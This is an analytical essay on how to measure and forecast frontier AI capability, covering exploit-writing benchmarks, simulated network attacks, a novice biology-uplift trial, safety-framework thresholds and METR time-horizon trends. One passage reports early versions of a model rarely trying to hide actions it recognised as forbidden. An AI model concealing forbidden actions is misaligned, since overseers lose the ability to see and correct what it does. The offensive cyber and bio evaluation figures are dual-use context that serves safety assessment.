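Opus 4.6 needed an average of 125 attempts to gain full control, while Mythos Preview needed 1.4. Getting an exploit is therefore cheaper with Mythos Preview unless each of its attempts costs about 90 times as much.

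If every full success passes through partial control, the table also shows that most of the improvement came from finishing exploits already under way. Mythos Preview reached partial control about 5.5 times as often as Opus 4.6. It then went on to full control 86% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, a 16-fold difference.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, whichever category of crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, the rate of full control fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. So most of the 181 exploits in the headline figure targeted the same two bugs. In a private search, a second exploit for the same bug adds almost nothing, so the number of different bugs a model can exploit matters more. Anthropic puts that number at four for Mythos Preview and one, unreliably, for Opus 4.6.

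### A new ability or a reliability gain

The answer differs from bug to bug. Opus 4.6 had exploited one of the four bugs at least once, so the rise on that bug is a reliability gain, which Li and Liu would call tail reweighting. Opus 4.6 had no recorded success on the other three, so by the reachability test Mythos Preview gained a new capability there. By Wang and colleagues' thresholds, the whole rise from 0.8% to 72.4% counts as a new capability. Because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are separate models, we can't tell from this comparison what any particular training step did. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and they attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

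The two answers would have supported different decisions about whether to release Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was already on general sale. If Mythos Preview had only made an existing ability more reliable, a patient attacker could already have used Opus 4.6 to get the same exploits for about $2,000 each, and holding the new model back would mainly have kept the price high. If the ability was new, attackers could not get it from any public model, and a general release would have given it to them. Tests of the older model would also have given little warning of it.

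Anthropic acted as though the ability was new, and limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source projects that would use it to secure their software. The comparison of four bugs to one supports that decision better than the comparison of 181 exploits to two. A month earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage, but it also called the model's two successes concerning and doubted that the gap would last.

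### Harder tests and the trend

Two later benchmarks cover many more flaws, so two easy bugs can't dominate the results. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known and repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Each model gets three attempts at each flaw in a plain version and three in a version that prompts it to use its whole budget. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved it on any flaw with the same scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

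A typical rival made 246 attempts without a success. This is strong evidence that the rivals' average success rate was very low, but six failures on a single flaw are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that flaw. The two successes with the proprietary scaffold also show that a score of zero depends on the setup as well as the model.

ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software and gives each model two hours per flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Those totals rise to 226 and 36 when exploits that used a different flaw from the assigned one are also counted. The gain extended beyond Firefox, though it was smaller than the Firefox numbers suggest. The benchmark's researchers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited at all. Later models have gone further, and Anthropic reports that Claude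 Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both of these benchmarks and on the Firefox test.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview's jump with earlier progress, using an index that combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were level, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview.

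An index like this can't show whether the jump was a new ability, because it averages success rates, and its benchmarks count success in different ways. The UK tests use the average success rate per attempt. Anthropic's test on financial contracts counts any success in eight attempts, and OpenAI's simulated networks count any success in sixteen. A rise from 20% to 90% adds 70 points to a single-attempt score but only 3 to a best-of-sixteen score. A rise from 1% to 15% adds 14 points to a single-attempt score and 78 to a best-of-sixteen score. So some parts of the index mostly reflect gains in reliability, and others mostly reflect tasks going from almost never succeeding to sometimes succeeding.

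Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws on record at 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and a large increase in attempts could explain much of the rise.

### What a result of zero proves

By the rule of three, a model that fails all n attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of up to about 3/n, or about 1.2% after 250 failures.

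A safety evaluator has to consider that together with the number of attempts attackers might make. If they make 10,000 in total, a 1.2% success rate would give them about 119 successes. To show that they should expect no more than one, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failures in a row, three times the attackers' total. Even then, the attackers could have a 63% chance of at least one success. Getting that chance below 5% would take nearly 600,000 failures in a row. Direct testing can't provide this assurance for a private search unless attempts are very cheap.

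Testing the stages of a task separately can help evaluators estimate a low success rate. Suppose a task has five stages and the model gets through each 20% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 3,100 attempts, so 250 attempts would most likely produce no successes. But 250 attempts at each stage would produce about 50 successes per stage, and the evaluator could multiply the rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. ExploitBench similarly scores 16 intermediate steps. The estimate is too low if the model finds a route the evaluator didn't think of, and too high if the way the model succeeds at one stage makes the next stage harder.

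A score of zero can also rise when the model or its token budget changes. Before the release of Mythos Preview, outside testers had an early snapshot attempt a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and it failed. The version Anthropic shared with partners in April completed the same exercise, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model scored zero out of ten. The testers had warned that their results were only a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

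The same arithmetic applies to harmful things a model does without being asked. Anthropic found that, in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its coding tool, early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden. A developer could easily miss behaviour that rare before release, but at a rate of one in a million, ten million sessions would produce about ten cases.

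### Faster and cheaper attacks without new weaknesses

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described something close to the private search in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said the agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel". The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

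The NCSC used "capability" in both senses when it said the agents' tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability" but also contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true. Attackers could already do each step, but an agent can try every possible entry point without tiring.

When attackers don't care whom they attack, they can make up for a low success rate by trying more targets. Suppose one organisation in 1,000 has left a password where an outsider can find it. An agent that checks 10,000 organisations will find about ten passwords, even though it fails 99.9% of the time. A human attacker might give up long before checking that many.

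The NCSC said, however, that the agents' activity in these attacks is noisy and easy to detect, and warned that this might change if the makers of the tools start to prioritise stealth.

### When every stage has to work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to take over from start to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, a task that would take a human expert more than ten hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests.

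Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the result doesn't establish 99% reliability. It does show that the best models can now complete a very long chain of steps. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a further gain in reliability would save an attacker little money.

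But the range had no security team, and a failed step used up only time and tokens. The simulated network therefore resembles the unwatched version of the 20-step break-in. An agent could succeed there twelve times out of twelve despite many clumsy steps, and be caught in the first hour on a real network. AISI says the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned against concluding that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

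To measure how much reliability matters in an operation where the attacker can be caught, AISI would have to put defenders on the range and end a run when they catch the agent. The difference between the success rates with and without defenders would show how much the agent depends on retrying without consequences.

### Laboratory work by novices

Making a biological weapon is an exposed operation for a different reason. Each attempt takes weeks, uses materials that are hard to get, and may fail without showing why. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or the internet.

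The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The whole-sequence figures come from about four people in one group and five in the other. They are compatible with anything from language models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth to nearly tripling it. Small gains at each stage could add up. A 24% relative improvement on each of five stages, like the one in growing cells, would roughly triple the completion rate if the stages were independent. No such effect appeared in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. The models are more than a year old,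 so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Neither completion of single stages nor the average result is a good measure of this hazard on its own. If 5% of novices can finish the sequence with or without AI, the number who try matters as much as the help they get.

### How safety frameworks word their thresholds

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. The companies revise these frameworks often, and the 2025 versions set thresholds in three ways.

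OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for cybersecurity at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could meet it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Automate" suggests regular success, but an attacker can automate a private search for flaws with a model that nearly always fails. The "Critical" threshold described a model that can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, but it didn't specify how many attempts the model could make on each system.

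One threshold in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. That could mean raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%. The threshold for AI research was full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, which is much closer to requiring reliable success, because someone who finished only one task in 100 could not do that job. Anthropic applied a similar test to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and judged, mainly from its own daily use, that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, even though it did very well on well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

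Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the question is whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of success multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from each success, so this criterion can cover both a rare success in a private search and a reliable one in an exposed operation. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how many attempts attackers would make, which they can't learn by testing the model.

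None of these thresholds specifies a success rate or a number of attempts. If any success counted, Opus 4.6 would have crossed a threshold for writing browser exploits, because it succeeded twice. If only reliable success counted, Opus 4.6 would have fallen far short, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold on two bugs but not on the rest. A threshold that included a budget, such as "a working exploit for less than $1,000 of computing", would have separated the two models without anyone having to define a capability.

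A company can also change how many attempts an attacker gets. In June 2026, Anthropic released a more capable successor to Mythos Preview in two versions. The general version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and was offered only to trusted partners. A company that monitors its service can also see repeated attempts and close the account. Neither measure works on a model that attackers run on their own computers. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to reach skill comparable to that of the Zero Energy solvers during 2027.

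## Forecasts built on reliability

The NCSC's forecast for 2027 doesn't include a success rate for the downloadable models. The rate affects the date, because a model may complete month-long jobs half the time years before it completes them almost every time.

Some forecasters treat a high success rate on long tasks as the capability that matters most. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, makes an early version of this argument. It observes that agents "struggle with stringing together longer sequences of actions more than they lack skills" for single steps. The best models of the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant. On this view, a model's first success at each kind of step is of little use to a forecaster, because businesses that want to leave an agent unsupervised need it to complete the whole sequence reliably.

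Autonomous research also depends on reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At that rate, an agent that had to do five such tasks in a row, with nobody checking or repeating any of them, would complete all five about 2% of the time.

Success rates also vary by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about 20% of the time. Succeeding at every check would raise that only to 25%, while doubling the success rate on inference coding would raise it to 40%.

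Some gaps in autonomous research don't look like unreliability, however. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November 2026 update, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent never produces a useful design, a forecaster has no success rate to extrapolate. The reliability view fits best where models already succeed sometimes, which mostly means work that a program can check.

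### The 50% and 80% trends

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates and considers their trends very similar. The older data support this. For OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon grew from 36 seconds to almost three hours. It was always between 3.5 and 6.8 times as long as the 80% horizon, and the ratio showed no clear trend.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
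|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | about 1 minute | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

The first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks, and the last comes from the larger set it introduced in January 2026. METR added the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026 and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to gentic.news, which cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had reached three to four hours by late May.

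The warning reflects how few long tasks the test has. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Even for Opus 4.6, whose estimate is below the 16-hour limit, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, partly to deal with this.

METR estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure is based on the fewest models. Changing the tasks also changed the result. The old set had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

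Forecasters can trust METR's doubling time more than its horizons, at least as far as human timings are concerned. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recomputed both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time too.

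METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, but it expects that horizon to follow a similar trend.

### How far the stricter horizons lag

If the trends are parallel, the choice of success rate doesn't change the speed of progress, but it does change the date on which a model reaches a given task length. METR's log-logistic curve gives the size of the delay. In that curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount, the slope, each time a task gets twice as long. At the 50% horizon, the odds are 1:1 and their logarithm is zero. An 80% success rate means odds of 4:1, and a 99% success rate means odds of 99:1. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the delays are

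80% horizon: ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings

99% horizon: ln(99) / 0.6 = 7.7 doublings.

If time horizons double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 10 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 33 months after.

A slope of 0.6 is a reasonable choice. When METR (2026) fitted a single slope to all models and corrected for errors in task lengths, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. The ratio of those horizons implies a slope of 0.58.

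The formula can also be checked roughly against an older model. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. On METR's newer set of tasks, that is also the 50% horizon of GPT-4, which came out 35 months earlier. If the estimate is right, the longest tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete almost every time are about as long as those GPT-4 completed half the time in 2023.

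Anyone repeating this calculation has to check the units of the slope. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original model with a slope per doubling of task length, while METR uses natural logarithms in its March 2026 note. A slope of 0.6 in the first form is 0.87 in the second. Using 0.6 in the March formula without converting it would give delays of 14 and 48 months instead of 10 and 33.

The choice of curve affects the 99% horizon more than the 80% horizon. The Weibull curve from the earlier comparison, with a shape parameter of 0.6, gives a delay of about 12 months for the 80% horizon and 44 months for the 99% horizon.

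All of these figures are based on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian doubt this because, in their analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are different task lengths, so one can stall while the other rises quickly.

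### When the two horizons separated

In late 2025, the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Whether progress looked unusually fast or almost absent depended on which figure someone tracked.

Part of the separation probably comes from two measurement problems described earlier, failures on very easy tasks and errors in the estimated task lengths. Both raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. When METR corrected for the errors in task lengths, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between the two fell from 10 to 6, close to that of the older models. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

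The next model made up much of the difference. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was three to four hours, it was about three times that of Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. So the two trends may be similar over several years but diverge for months at a time. A forecaster who relies on one or two recent models can easily mistake such a divergence for a lasting change.

### Measuring agents against people

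People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for "human level". METR's fitted curve for its human testers implies that they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. A standard of 50% or 80% would then be far above human performance.

One independent analysis of METR's data replaces the fixed success rate with a *human-relative horizon*, the longest task on which the agent is more reliable than the people METR tested. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2.3 hours, but it succeeds more often than those people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 7 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

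The formula explains why the growth is so fast. Let a be the logarithm of an agent's odds of success on a one-minute task and s its slope, and let a′ and s′ be the same quantities for people. The two curves cross where

log₂(horizon in minutes) = (a − a′) / (s − s′).

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit, even if the agent has improved only a little. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two slopes were so close that the formula gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated people would do twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the model's horizon falls to 36 minutes.

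The analyst warned against taking the larger figure literally. A forecast based on the general trend was that AI would match METR's human testers at every task length around the middle of 2026, or in 2027 if better-motivated people performed better. Matching the testers would not mean matching people at work in general, and the November results on test design and philosophical arguments suggest that models do not yet match people at work in general.

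The human-relative measure suits someone choosing between an agent and a person for the same job. But a company that needs an almost perfect result wouldn't accept a 3% success rate just because a person would do no better. The measurements are also too fragile to use for forecasting a date.

### How much several attempts would add

Horizons could grow because models become more reliable at tasks they already sometimes solve, or because they start to solve tasks they never solved. If greater reliability explained all the growth, an older model given several attempts at each task would match a newer model given one.

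In METR's data, GPT-5 solved about two thirds of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours at least once in six attempts. Those are odds of 2:1, which with a slope of 0.6 correspond to ln(2) / 0.6, or about 1.2 doublings. As a rough estimate, someone with six attempts and a way to recognise success would therefore see a 50% horizon of about five hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes.

At the usual pace, 1.2 doublings take about five months. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after GPT-5, had almost the same horizon with one attempt as this estimate gives GPT-5 with six attempts.

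If attempts were independent and every task of a given length were equally hard, six attempts would add 3.5 doublings, and eight, the number pass@8 uses, would add four, or about 17 months of progress. The real benefit is smaller because GPT-5 tends to fail the same tasks every time.

By this estimate, making GPT-5 succeed every time on tasks it sometimes solves would add months of progress, not years. GPT-5's horizon is 4.7 doublings longer than GPT-4's, and giving GPT-5 six attempts at each task would add only about a quarter as many. The estimate assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate for six attempts as for one. It also counts a task as unsolvable after only six failures.

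### Results from real research work

Companies' records of their own work pose a sharper challenge to the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's researchers, and Google has released similar data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares both with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate.

METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam relies on estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. By these estimates, the best 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the estimates were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's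 internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

The largest of these ratios depend on a long extrapolation. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, eight times METR's limit for reliable measurement. But the three to four hours reported for Mythos Preview would still be 15 to 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the extrapolation can't explain the whole gap.

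One possible explanation, which Naam's article considers as an objection, is that some real tasks are impossible as set. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to average 80%, but only 59% of the others to average 50%. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. Naam also considers the objections that the index may be a poor stand-in for METR's tests and that Anthropic, whose detailed data are not public, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

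OpenAI's two figures suggest that the required success rate matters more for real work than for METR's tasks. If agents succeed 46% of the time at around three hours and 80% of the time at 12 minutes, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 each time task length doubles. The 99% horizon would then be 11 or 12 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with 7.7 for METR's tasks. This assumes that both figures describe similar tasks and models, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond 80%.

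### How far forecast dates move

The table below projects when an agent could complete a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours). It starts from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and uses the lags calculated above.

| Time per doubling | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
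| 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 | April 2032 |

At 50% success, moving from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the forecast date by 13 months. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays it by 22 to 49 months. The required success rate can therefore affect the forecast more than disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The dates apply to tasks like METR's and would all be later if the starting horizon were nearer the corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes.

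Two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close once converted to the same success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January a horizon of 24 hours at 50% success. In early May, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected a horizon of three to four hours at 80% success, according to gentic.news. With a slope of 0.6, Cotra's 24 hours is equivalent to 4.8 hours at 80%, so the forecasts were one to three months of progress apart. Both were too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, already thought the January forecast much too conservative after Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview reached the superforecasters' figure by late May.

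The choice of success rate also affects how wrong a forecast appears. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, became well known for predicting extremely rapid progress. A simplified curve from the project put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which a critic called strong evidence against the forecasting model behind the curve. One of the forecasters replied that the full model fitted GPT-5 better than the simplified curve.

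By the end of 2025, the best measured 80% horizon was about half an hour, roughly an eighth of the four hours the curve predicted. The equivalent prediction at 50% would have been about 20 hours, roughly four times the measured 4 hours 49 minutes. If the report about Mythos Preview is right, models reached the four-hour 80% horizon around five months later than the curve predicted.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged progress at 50%. An eight-hour horizon by August 2025 would have been a sign of very fast progress, but GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months at that year's pace. At 80%, it was 4.3 doublings short, or about 19 months. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at 50% only six months later, though METR's corrected estimate is slightly below eight.

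Another published projection is that horizons will reach six months by early 2028 if they keep doubling every three and a half months, and that this would probably be enough to double the pace of AI companies' research. The projection follows METR's headline trend, which is for 50% success. If faster research required 80% success, the date would be about eight months later, in late 2028. At 99%, it would be about 27 months later, in the spring of 2030. The author's best guess is that growth will slow to one doubling every seven months, which would double both delays.
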